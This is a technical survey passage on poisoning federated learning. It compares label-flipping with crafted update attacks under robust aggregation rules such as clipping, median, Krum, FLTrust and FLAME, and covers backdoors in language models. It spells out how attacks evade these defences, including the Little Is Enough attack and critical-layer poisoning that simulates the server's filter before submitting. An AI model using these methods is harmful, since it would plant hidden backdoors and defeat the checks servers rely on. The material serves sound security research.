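Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently private model contains no backdoor. They prove this for linear models and support it with experiments for deep networks. But a meaningful privacy guarantee would require far more noise than a usable network can tolerate. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so in a model with a million parameters, the noise vector would be about 4,800 times as long as the longest update the server allows. Reducing the noise enough to keep the network usable makes the formal guarantee correspondingly weak.

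### Control of size and control of direction

This example shows how robust aggregation rules change the difference between flipping labels and writing the update directly. Suppose a model has two parameters, and increasing the first strengthens a backdoor. Nine honest clients send changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the first parameter. Each of their full updates has length less than 1.

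The tenth client flips labels, trains as prescribed and obtains the update (1, 2). An update poisoner could multiply this by ten and send (10, 20). It could also send (1, 0), which changes only the first parameter, the one that carries the backdoor. The table shows how far that parameter moves if the server clips updates to length 1, takes the median, or drops the highest and lowest values.

| Tenth client's update | Plain average | Clipped average | Median | Trimmed mean |
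|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest clients only) | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.1 | −0.071 |
| (1, 2), from flipped labels | 0.04 | −0.015 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |
| (10, 20), boosted | 0.94 | −0.015 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |
| (1, 0), written directly | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.0375 |

Under plain averaging, boosting makes the backdoor step more than 20 times as large. Clipping removes this benefit because (1, 2) and (10, 20) point in the same direction, so both become (0.447, 0.894). The honest clients' first coordinates add up to −0.6, so the clipped average in that coordinate is (−0.6 + 0.447)/10, or about −0.015, and the honest clients weaken the backdoor. The update (1, 0) is already within the limit, so clipping leaves it unchanged and it moves the model towards the backdoor by 0.04.

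Clipping therefore controls the size of an update but leaves the attacker free to choose its direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between a malicious update and the backdoor direction, the most that the update can add to the clipped average in that direction is

$$\frac{M}{n}\cos\theta$$

For the label flipper, $\cos\theta$ is 0.447, so an attacker who writes its update directly can have at most 2.2 times as much influence as the label flipper. In a large network, the label flipper's update may be much closer to a right angle with the most useful direction, which would make the difference greater. A data poisoner can improve its update's direction by training on more backdoor examples and fewer ordinary ones, though this may reduce the model's normal accuracy.

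A loose limit also leaves some room for boosting. If the label flipper's training had produced (0.2, 0.4), the server would have used it unchanged, and the average would have been −0.04. An update poisoner could have scaled that update up to the limit and raised the average to −0.015. Clipping works best when the limit is close to the length of ordinary updates.

The median and the trimmed mean each give the same result for all three malicious updates, because each update has the largest value on the list, whether that value is 1 or 10. Any value of 0 or more has the same effect on this median, as does any value of 0.2 or more on this trimmed mean. A label flipper that reaches 0.2 therefore has as much influence over the parameter as any update poisoner could have. The malicious client still halves the median's move away from the backdoor and nearly halves the trimmed mean's.

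FLTrust restricts an update's direction as well as its size. Suppose the server's own data produce the update (0, 0.5), which changes only the second parameter. The update (1, 0) is at a right angle to the server's update, so it gets a trust score of 0. The label flipper's (1, 2) gets a score of 0.894 and is still used, because much of it agrees with the server's update. An update poisoner would do best with something close to (1, 1), which would give it about 25% more influence on the backdoor than the label flipper has. Cao and colleagues designed an attack tailored to FLTrust, but it is untargeted because it tries to reverse the progress of training.

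Zhang and colleagues note that rules such as the median and Krum limit the distance between their output and the honest average but don't ensure that the output points the same way as the true gradient. In the example, the clipped average of 0.04 is only 0.107 from the honest average of −0.067 but has the opposite sign. Such reversals are easiest when the honest average is close to zero, as it is late in training. In an untargeted attack called inner product manipulation, malicious clients exploit this by submitting a negative multiple of the honest updates.

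### Many small changes at once

The median and the trimmed mean limit how far an attacker can move each parameter, but small shifts can add up across a model that may have millions of parameters. In the example, the malicious client shifted the trimmed mean by about 0.03. Suppose that moving any one of 10,000 parameters by 1 would change the loss on the backdoor examples by 0.001. Shifting one parameter by 0.03 in the direction that helps the attacker would then lower that loss by only 0.00003, but shifting all 10,000 this way would lower it by about 0.3.

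This weakness also appears in the theory. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the errors that different rules can have, assuming only that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction. For the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The best possible rules avoid this growth, which amounts to a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

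Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this idea. Earlier defences assumed that an attacker had to change some parameters a lot, whereas theirs changes many parameters a little and stays within the range of honest values. It works in three steps:

1. The malicious clients train honestly on their own data. For each parameter $j$, they compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their results. If all clients' data come from the same distribution, these are good estimates of the honest clients' values too.
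2. They choose a number $z$ small enough that some honest clients will probably lie further from the mean than $z$ standard deviations.
3. They train a backdoored model, starting from the means, with a penalty for leaving the range $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$. They move any value still outside the range to its edge, and all submit the resulting vector.

In the untargeted version described earlier, they skip the backdoor training.

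If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, they need two honest clients on their side of the list to form a majority of 26 and control the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can be as large as 1.75. Their formula divides by all 50 clients, although only the 26 honest ones can supply the two extra values. Zhang and colleagues give a corrected formula, which allows a $z$ of up to about 1.43. The backdoor experiments used a much smaller $z$ of 0.2.

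The same vector also gets past Krum. If honest values vary independently around the mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is typically $2d\sigma^2$, because both deviate from the mean. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is typically only $(1 + z^2)d\sigma^2$, or $1.04d\sigma^2$ when $z$ is 0.2. The malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum is likely to select it. The identical copies from other malicious clients lower its score further.

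When Krum selects a malicious update, the server applies it undiluted, whereas plain averaging mixes it with the honest updates. If 24% of clients in a round shift a parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Replacing averaging with Krum can therefore protect a server against huge changes but make it more vulnerable to small, coordinated ones.

Krum also checks only the total distance between updates, so an attacker doesn't have to spread its changes evenly. In a model with a million parameters, shifting every parameter by 0.2 standard deviations moves the update a total distance of 200 standard deviations. An attacker could instead shift a single parameter by 200 standard deviations and stay at the same distance from the honest average. The median and the trimmed mean would stop this attack.

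A label flipper changes many parameters too, but it can't adjust them individually. Some changes may fall outside the range of honest updates, where a trimmed mean discards them, while others are much smaller than the rule would allow. An update poisoner can set every change to the permitted value most useful to the attacker. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) point out in *Stealth by Conformity* that robust rules generally treat malicious updates as outliers and tolerate the largest deviations where honest updates vary most.

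### Why convergence does not exclude a backdoor

Shejwalkar and colleagues list convergence as the theoretical basis for the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, and report no established theory for norm clipping. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", meaning that its gradient is small compared with the differences between honest clients' gradients. Yin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error for the median and the trimmed mean. Both results concern the loss on data from the honest distribution, so neither rules out a backdoor, which affects inputs that are rare or absent in that data.

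If no honest client has inputs with the trigger, two models can have the same loss on honest data even though only one contains the backdoor. In the earlier two-feature example, honest clients with only ordinary cars never changed the weight on the "green" feature. Their loss is the same whatever that weight is, so proving that the loss reaches its minimum doesn't rule out a backdoor stored there. A median would protect this weight, because all the honest clients would submit a change of zero. In a real network, though, honest clients submit different changes for most parameters, and the attacker can choose malicious changes within the range of the honest ones.

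Honest clients may also have a few of the inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Suppose one test image in 1,000 is a green car. A model that classifies every green car as a bird loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so it would satisfy a convergence guarantee that allows a slightly larger error.

The attacker also has the most freedom in the "almost flat" region. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that once the gradient is small compared with the noise, malicious clients can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

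Baruch and colleagues showed that a model can converge and still acquire a backdoor. In their MNIST experiment, 12 of 51 clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. Under both the trimmed mean and Krum, the final model classified every test image with the attacker's pixel pattern as a 0. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point from the 96.1% reached without an attack.

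## Do robust rules narrow or widen the gap in experiments?

Robust rules narrow the gap between the two attackers when the update poisoner depends on boosting, but widen it when the poisoner shapes its update to look honest. Under clipping or a trimmed mean, a boosted backdoor can do worse than ordinary trigger poisoning. Krum and Multi-Krum can block ordinary trigger poisoning almost completely and still accept most updates designed to pass them. Few experiments test both attackers in the same federation, and those that do often give one of them more rounds or more careful tuning.

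### Clipping against boosted backdoors

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested clipping on a federation of digit writers from the EMNIST dataset, with one malicious client among the 30 in every round. The attacker wanted the model to classify the 7s of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images in all, as 1s. To stay within the clipping limit $M$, the attacker kept its local model within a distance of $M/30$ of the shared model during training, then multiplied the update by 30.

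The backdoor still worked at limits of 10 and 5, but a limit of 3 largely stopped it, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. At a limit of 5, adding a small amount of Gaussian noise also weakened the backdoor and reduced accuracy only slightly.

Sun and colleagues did not test a data poisoner, so their experiment shows how much clipping weakens boosting but not how the two attackers compare under clipping. The update lengths suggest that clipping removes most of boosting's advantage. If a data poisoner's update has length 2, which is longer than most honest updates, a limit of 3 leaves it unchanged. An update poisoner could make the same update 30 times as long without clipping, but only 1.5 times as long under this limit.

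The 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues tested both attackers against the same robust rules. As in their tests of plain averaging, 10% of clients were malicious and the trigger was a fixed pixel pattern. The data poisoner was active for 300 rounds and the boosted attacker for one. The table gives attack success rates. The geometric median, one of these rules, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

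| Rule | CIFAR-10, trigger poisoning | CIFAR-10, boosted | Handwriting, trigger poisoning | Handwriting, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

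Clipping and the trimmed mean reverse which of the two attacks is stronger. They almost eliminate the boosted backdoor, while trigger poisoning works about as well as it does under plain averaging, or better. Dao and colleagues explain that boosted updates stood out, while the data poisoner's updates differed only slightly from honest ones because less than a third of its training images carried the trigger.

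However, the two attackers didn't have the same number of chances. On CIFAR-10, the server picked about one malicious client per round, so the data poisoner contributed roughly 300 updates, while the other attacker made a single boosted attack. An attacker who can write its own updates could also have taken part for 300 rounds and kept each update just within the clipping limit. At worst, it could have submitted the same updates as the data poisoner. The table therefore shows that a single boosted attack fails against clipping, but it doesn't show that data poisoning is the stronger attack.

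### Backdoors on rare inputs

Clipping did not stop the "edge-case backdoors" that Wang and colleagues planted in 2020. These backdoors target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in anyone's data. The researchers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative for a tweet classifier.

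The inputs are unaltered, so a client that already has such photographs could plant the backdoor by flipping labels alone. An attacker without them has to add them to its dataset, which requires control of the features as well as the labels.

The attacks worked well when rare inputs made up more than half of the poisoned dataset, but the backdoor was weak when the dataset contained few rare inputs or only rare inputs. Wang and colleagues think that too few backdoor examples may explain why data poisoning had failed in earlier work. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 image experiments, backdoor images made up 31% of each batch.

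Wang and colleagues compared three attackers. The first trained as prescribed on poisoned data. The second controlled its training procedure and kept its local model within a fixed distance of the shared one. The third did the same and also boosted its update, up to the same limit. In every tenth round, one malicious client joined nine honest ones, so about 1% of all updates were malicious. The table shows which backdoors got past each rule on CIFAR-10 images and on tweets.

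| Rule | Data poisoning | Norm-limited training | Norm-limited training with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Geometric median | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Multi-Krum | Blocked on images, passes on tweets | Passes | Passes |
| Krum | Blocked | Passes | Not tested |
| Weak noise | Plotted but not classified | Passes | Passes |

The results are plotted as curves and summarized in words, so backdoors described as passing a rule may differ in strength. Control of the training procedure is the important extra power in this comparison, because a client that limited the length of its own update passed every rule without needing to choose the update's values freely.

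Wang and colleagues attribute the data poisoner's failures to the length of its updates, because training on mislabelled rare images usually moved its model far from the shared one. A data poisoner might be able to shorten its updates by training on less data. If the protocol fixes the number of epochs and the batch size, a client with a smaller dataset takes fewer steps and will usually submit a shorter update. The experiments don't include any attempt to shorten the data poisoner's updates, although Wang and colleagues carefully tuned the distance limit for the other two attackers.

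The honest clients' data probably explains why clipping worked for Sun and colleagues but failed here. In the digit experiment, honest clients had correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so their updates counteracted the attack in later rounds. When no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest plane, the attacker's small clipped updates can accumulate, even if the attacker appears only once in ten rounds. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the backdoor weakened as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

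Rare inputs may also need a smaller change to the model. Suppose the attacker changes one layer's weights by a matrix $\Delta$. Let $x$ be the features entering that layer for a backdoor input, and $x'$ those for an ordinary input. The attacker wants to change the layer's output for $x$ by a vector $c$ and leave the output for $x'$ alone, so $\Delta x = c$ and $\Delta x' = 0$. Subtracting gives $\Delta(x - x') = c$, and therefore

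$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

If $c$ has length 4 and the nearest ordinary input is 2 away, the weights have to change by at least 2. If that input is 8 away, a change of 0.5 may be enough, and a clipping limit is much less likely to block a change that small.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the weight change needed to create a backdoor. If small alterations to the inputs can fool the model, a correspondingly small change to one layer's weights is enough. The proof assumes that the features of all the training examples at that layer are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are examples, a condition few real networks meet.

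Krum succeeded against the data poisoner, but it also rejected honest clients. In another run, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled images of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected any of those clients. Multi-Krum selected such clients only occasionally, when several appeared in the same round. The rules therefore excluded the clients whose training would have corrected the backdoor, which helps any attacker whose update is accepted.

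### How Krum can adopt a backdoored model

If Krum selects a malicious client's update, the attack has the effect of model replacement without boosting, so Wang and colleagues did not test the boosted attack against Krum.

The distances that let the Little Is Enough attack get past Krum also show roughly how far a malicious update can be from the honest average. If each of the $d$ parameters has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, honest updates lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their average, and the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. A malicious update at distance $r$ from the average has a squared distance of about $d\sigma^2 + r^2$ to each honest update.

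A single malicious update will therefore tend to win if

$$d\sigma^2 + r^2 < 2d\sigma^2, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

To pass Krum, a lone attacker's update only needs to be closer to the average than a typical honest client's update is. Late in training the honest average is short, so any short update lies near it. This fits the result that updates from norm-limited training passed Krum, while the data poisoner's longer updates did not.

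Attackers who collude can move their updates further from the honest mean. Suppose 20 of 100 clients submit identical malicious updates. Krum sums 78 squared distances for each candidate, 19 of which are zero for a malicious one. The condition for selecting a malicious update becomes $59(d\sigma^2 + r^2) < 78 \times 2d\sigma^2$, which allows $r$ to reach about $1.28\sigma\sqrt{d}$. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that directly optimises the malicious update to rank well under Krum's selection rule.

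Boosted updates lie far from the honest ones, but Dao and colleagues report that a boosted backdoor succeeded 75.8% of the time under Krum on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the boosted updates being close to one another, which biased the selection. Under Krum's scoring, this can work only if malicious clients make up at least half of the round. If $m$ of the $n$ updates form a tight, distant group, each has $m - 1$ close neighbours, while each honest update has $n - m - 1$.

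The number of malicious clients in that round is unclear. Dao and colleagues say that all of them took part at once, but on CIFAR-10 that would mean ten malicious clients in a round of ten, with no honest ones. The 75.8% success rate is therefore poor evidence that a minority of clients can defeat Krum by boosting their updates. On the handwriting data, the same attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

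### Poisoning only a few layers

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the widest gap in favour of update poisoning. It found that a small part of a network can carry a whole backdoor. In a five-layer image classifier, copying a single layer from a backdoored model into an honest one made the backdoor work, and removing that layer from the backdoored model disabled the backdoor.

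Their attack uses this to make the malicious update less conspicuous:

1. The malicious client trains an honest model on clean data, then continues training a copy of it on triggered images to obtain a backdoored model.
2. It replaces the layers of the backdoored model with honest ones, one at a time, and ranks the layers by how much each replacement weakens the backdoor.
3. It copies layers from the backdoored model into the honest one in that order, until the backdoor works nearly as well as it did in the backdoored model.
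4. It submits the backdoored versions of these layers. For all the other layers, it submits the average of the honest models that the malicious clients have trained.

Before submitting, the client uses those honest models to simulate the server's filter, and it poisons fewer layers if the filter would reject the update. Copying most layers from an average brings the update closer to the centre of the honest ones. Suppose a fully backdoored model is a squared distance of 100 from the honest average, with the critical layers contributing 10. Replacing all the non-critical layers with the honest average would cut the squared distance to 10 and keep most of the backdoor.

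Zhuang and colleagues compared this attack with BadNets, an ordinary trigger-poisoning attack. The federation had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server selected 10 clients per round. The table gives average backdoor success on heterogeneous data, for a large network (VGG19) trained on CIFAR-10 and a small one trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Rule | VGG19, trigger poisoning | VGG19, critical layers | Small network, trigger poisoning | Small network, critical layers |
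|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.7% | 83.6% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 7.8% | 75.9% | 0.4% | 74.9% |
| FLAME | 7.8% | 60.7% | 0.1% | 74.9% |
| FLTrust | 67.3% | 65.4% | 69.0% | 77.1% |

Under plain averaging, the critical-layer attack did slightly better than trigger poisoning on the large network and worse on the small one. Multi-Krum and FLAME created most of the gap between the two attacks. For VGG19, Multi-Krum accepted 10% of the trigger-poisoned updates and 91% of the critical-layer updates. It accepted only 34% of the honest updates during the critical-layer attack.

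A poisoned update that the defense accepts may still fail to plant a working backdoor. In a test with evenly distributed data, the attackers poisoned the same number of layers but chose layers that were not critical. FLAME accepted 98.5% of these updates, yet the backdoor worked only 3% of the time on VGG19. On ResNet18, another large network, it worked 46% of the time, compared with 90% when the attackers chose the critical layers.

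FLTrust did not produce a clear gap. The critical-layer attack averaged 65.4% on VGG19, but the standard deviation over five runs was 32 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues also found that boosted updates were further from the other updates than BadNets updates were, by Krum's measure, so they left boosting out of their main comparisons. A distance filter is therefore more likely to reject boosted updates than updates from plain data poisoning, and least likely to reject updates built to sit near the centre.

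The attacker must control what the client submits, because the prescribed training would change every layer. A client that controlled only its training procedure might approximate the attack by freezing the layers that aren't critical, but it couldn't as easily replace them with an average of other clients' models.

The critical-layer attacker also tried to escape detection by simulating the server's filter before submitting an update, whereas BadNets includes no step for evading a filter.

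### Data poisoning that adapts

Dao and colleagues' benchmark shows how much of this gap a better data-poisoning attack can close. All the attacks in the table below work through poisoned training examples. The task was CIFAR-10, and the attackers again controlled 10% of all clients and took part over 300 rounds.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 5.1% | 12.2% | 84.2% |
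| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 32.5% | 35.4% | 58.0% |
| A3FL (optimised patch) | 96.9% | 31.9% | 60.5% | 99.6% |
| IBA (trigger generator) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The results for a fixed pattern under Multi-Krum agree well with those of Zhuang and colleagues, but the results for FLAME do not. Zhuang and colleagues found that FLAME reduced the success rate of trigger poisoning to below 10%, whereas in Dao and colleagues' experiments the backdoor worked 84% of the time and FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. The intensity of the poisoning may explain much of the difference. Dao and colleagues' attackers mixed triggered images with a larger number of ordinary ones and started after the model had converged, both of which tend to keep malicious updates close to honest ones. The update poisoner's large advantage under FLAME in the 2023 results therefore seems to depend on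 the data poisoner being unusually easy to detect.

A3FL uses the current shared model to adjust a small patch so that the model already tends towards the target class when the patch is present. The backdoor therefore depends less on the malicious updates. The benchmark gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious clients in each round. It removed 84.5% of A3FL's updates, but the remaining 15.5% were enough for a success rate of 60.5%.

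IBA's perfect score is partly due to its triggers, which fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. No aggregation rule can remove a weakness left by honest training, so comparing IBA's success rate with a fixed trigger's exaggerates the effect of the poisoned updates. Both IBA and A3FL need coordinated clients with access to the shared model, which a person who only mislabels photographs would not have.

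Rare-input backdoors evaded Krum more easily than they had in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On handwriting data split by writer, data poisoning reached 96.5% under Krum, compared with 91.6% under plain averaging. Multi-Krum detected 83.5% of the malicious updates from this attack on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1% on handwriting. A likely reason is that each client has a single person's handwriting, which makes honest updates differ so much that updates trained on rare digits no longer stand out.

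These tests don't settle how the strongest data poisoner compares with the strongest update poisoner. The benchmark's survey of methods includes the critical-layer attack, but its main tests of robust rules use data poisoning and simple boosting. Its data poisoners could also change their training settings, which gave them more freedom than attackers who can edit only data.

Bugs in the published code of several attacks also distorted some earlier comparisons by inflating the attacks' reported success, according to Dao and colleagues. The original code for A3FL, a data-poisoning attack, allowed pixel values that no valid image could have, and correcting this made the attack considerably weaker. The code for 3DFed, an update-poisoning attack built to evade detection, miscalculated distances inside one of the defences, which made that defence worse at finding malicious updates.

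### Attacks on general accuracy

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) found that crafted updates did more damage than label flipping in untargeted attacks under robust rules.

Zhang and colleagues outline the version of that attack aimed at Krum. The malicious clients first train honestly to estimate whether each parameter $i$ is about to rise or fall, and record this as $s_i = +1$ or $-1$. They then submit a model that moves every parameter the other way by the same amount:

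$$w_i^{\text{mal}} = w_i - \lambda s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the parameter's value in the shared model. A larger $\lambda$ does more damage but makes Krum less likely to choose the update. The attackers simulate Krum on the models they have, search for a $\lambda$ that gets their update selected, and add more crafted copies if the search fails. Label flipping usually replaces each label according to a fixed scheme, so it has no comparable setting to tune. The comparison is therefore between an attack optimised against Krum and one that is not adapted to it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's later results suggest that choosing the labels carefully would have narrowed the gap.

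Robust rules narrow the gap when the update attack is cruder. *FedReason* (2026), which proposes using a language model to weight clients' updates, includes a test with three malicious clients out of ten. These clients submitted large updates with the signs reversed in one set of runs and flipped labels in another. Without an attack, accuracy was about 87.8%.

| Rule | Accuracy with sign-flipped updates | Accuracy with flipped labels |
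|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Chance level | 78.9% |
| Median and trimmed mean | 51–57% | 71–72% |
| Krum | 51–57% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 86.0% | 86.2% |

Plain averaging produced a very large gap, because large reversed updates overwhelmed the honest ones while flipped labels did limited harm. The median and the trimmed mean reduced it to between 14 and 21 percentage points. FLTrust nearly closed it, keeping the model close to its normal accuracy under both attacks. Krum also nearly closed it, but its accuracy was low under both, probably because it kept one client's update per round and so discarded six of the seven honest ones. A small gap can therefore mean either that a rule resists both attacks or that the rule itself greatly reduces accuracy. These figures come from only two runs per setting.

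Sign flipping is also far from the most damaging update attack. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested several update attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 30% malicious clients. Multi-Krum reached 72.6% accuracy when the attackers sent random noise, 55.2% under sign flipping and 38.7% under the Little Is Enough attack. The order was reversed for the trimmed mean, which reached 9.6%, 47.2% and 59.0% under the same three attacks. The measured gap between label flipping and update poisoning under a given rule therefore depends heavily on which update attack the researchers chose. A fair comparison would use the most damaging update attack for each rule and the most damaging choice of labels.

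Krum can also remove the gap by rejecting the malicious client every time. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested models that predict engine faults in a federation of four clients. Under Krum, label flipping and two attacks that reversed and enlarged the gradient all gave the same result, a score of 23.81 with a standard deviation of 10.01 over five runs. The simplest explanation is that Krum chose the same honest updates in all three cases. A trigger backdoor in the same federation succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% under Krum.

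Four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee, which needs at least five when one is malicious. With four, Krum scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Krum worked in these runs, but two colluding clients could defeat it by submitting identical updates. The median and the trimmed mean are also the same rule here, because removing the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median.

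Differences in training methods make such results even harder to combine. Zhang and colleagues record which training method each attack was designed for. Most of the untargeted update attacks they list assume that clients send a single gradient, while label flipping and BadNets come from centralised training. Running all of them in FedAvg, where clients train for several epochs, may weaken some attacks more than others before any robust rule is applied.

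### Language models

Dao and colleagues tested backdoors in two language models, a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and ALBERT, a small transformer that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets. The attackers controlled 10% of clients, poisoned all of their training examples and used model replacement for 200 rounds. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack ended. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began.

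These tests did not include data poisoning, which might also have worked with that fraction of malicious clients. On Reddit data, the 2018 data-poisoning baseline of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed at most 2.5% of clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy under plain averaging.

*FedLNS* (2026), a defence for federated large language models, by contrast tests only corrupted labels. Malicious clients leave the input text unchanged and corrupt all their training targets, which is label flipping in the strict sense. In the main experiments, 80 of 200 clients are malicious and the server selects 20 per round, so an average round has eight malicious clients, the most that Krum's guarantee allows among 20. Random selection will exceed that limit in about four rounds out of ten, which makes this a severe test of Multi-Krum even against an attacker who can change only labels. However, the settings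 for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean vary with the malicious fraction, which a real server would have to guess.

Wang and colleagues compared data poisoning with direct update poisoning on text, using an LSTM (an older and much smaller kind of language model) to classify tweets. They spread the tweets at random over 1,948 clients, which made the honest updates more alike than if each client had one person's tweets. Data poisoning got past Multi-Krum but not Krum, while norm-limited training, the direct attack, got past both.

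## When does plain averaging resist flipped labels better than a robust rule?

Plain averaging can beat a robust rule when honest clients' data differ so much that a client with wrong labels is no more unusual than an honest one. Looking for outliers then does little to find the attacker, and it lowers accuracy because the server discards honest clients. Peng and colleagues proved a version of this for attackers who can change only labels. The result concerns the model's general performance on honest data, so it doesn't cover backdoors.

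### The error under each kind of rule

The analysis uses three quantities. Heterogeneity $\xi$ is, as before, the furthest that any honest client's gradient lies from the honest average $\nabla f(w)$. $A$ is the corresponding limit for malicious clients, whose gradients $\nabla \tilde f_k$ come from mislabelled data:

$$\max_{k\ \text{malicious}} \lVert \nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le A$$

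The malicious fraction $\delta$ is a share of all clients, and every client takes part in every round.

If the malicious gradients have mean $\bar g$, plain averaging misses the honest average by

$$(1-\delta)\nabla f + \delta \bar g - \nabla f = \delta(\bar g - \nabla f)$$

which has length at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's error depends on the honest clients instead. Each rule has a constant $\rho$ such that its output is never further from the honest average than $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation, so it misses by at most $\rho\xi$. Peng and colleagues prove that these errors carry over to training. After many rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient is on average of order $\delta^2A^2$ under plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ under a robust rule. They call this the learning error. It would be zero if training had reached a minimum of the honest clients' loss.

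The guarantee for averaging is useful only if $A$, the distance between a malicious client's gradient and the honest average, is bounded. A client that writes its own update can make $A$ as large as it likes, which is why model replacement works. In softmax regression, a client that can only change labels cannot do this, because an example's gradient is at most $2\lVert x \rVert$ long whatever its label. $A$ is therefore at most four times the length of the longest feature vector. Peng and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, but $A$ stayed bounded when they measured it in two small ones.

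The paper also proves that some error is unavoidable. Suppose nine of ten clients submit 0 and one submits 1. If the client that submitted 1 is malicious, the honest average is 0. If that client is honest but has unusual data, and one of the others is malicious, the honest average is 1/9. A rule that doesn't know which clients are honest gives the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1/18 in one of them. In general, no such rule can guarantee a learning error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2, \xi^2)$.

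The table compares the rules, omitting constant factors. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a reference point and then averages the updates. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average of those that remain. The last two columns give the error as a multiple of $\xi^2$.

| Rule | Order of error | $A = \xi$, $\delta = 0.3$ | $A = 5\xi$, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
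| Plain averaging | $\delta^2A^2$ | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 9.0 | 0.020 |
| Lower bound | $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Averaging matches the lower bound and beats the robust rules when mislabelled gradients are no further out than honest ones, but the robust rules do better when mislabelled gradients are five times as far out. On these figures, averaging beats the trimmed mean when $A$ is less than $\xi/(1-2\delta)$, which is $1.25\xi$ with 10% malicious clients and $2.5\xi$ with 30%.

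This comparison is only an illustration, because it depends heavily on the constants. For ten clients, one of them malicious, the proof for the trimmed mean gives $\rho = 1.125$. This raises the trimmed mean's entry in the last column from 0.016 to 1.27, so averaging again has the lower bound. For centred clipping, the entry rises from 0.10 to 2.4. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

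How $A$ compares with $\xi$ depends on how the data are spread across clients. If all clients have similar data, $\xi$ is close to zero but a mislabelling client still stands out. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$. This result is loose, since with ten classes and nine honest clients their bounds would still allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$. They also measured the two in that setting and found them close together, which is better evidence than the bounds.

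### Experiments with one mislabelling client in ten

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One of ten clients was malicious. It either replaced each label $y$ with $9 - y$ or, in a stronger attack, repeatedly changed each label to the class to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. Both attacks were untargeted, and the experiments measured overall accuracy.

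When data was spread evenly across clients, averaging had no advantage, and in softmax regression it was clearly the worst rule. With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed against label flipping, were best or joint best on most tasks. When each client held data from a single class, averaging was best on all three tasks, and the trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. The ranking was generally the same with two or three malicious clients.

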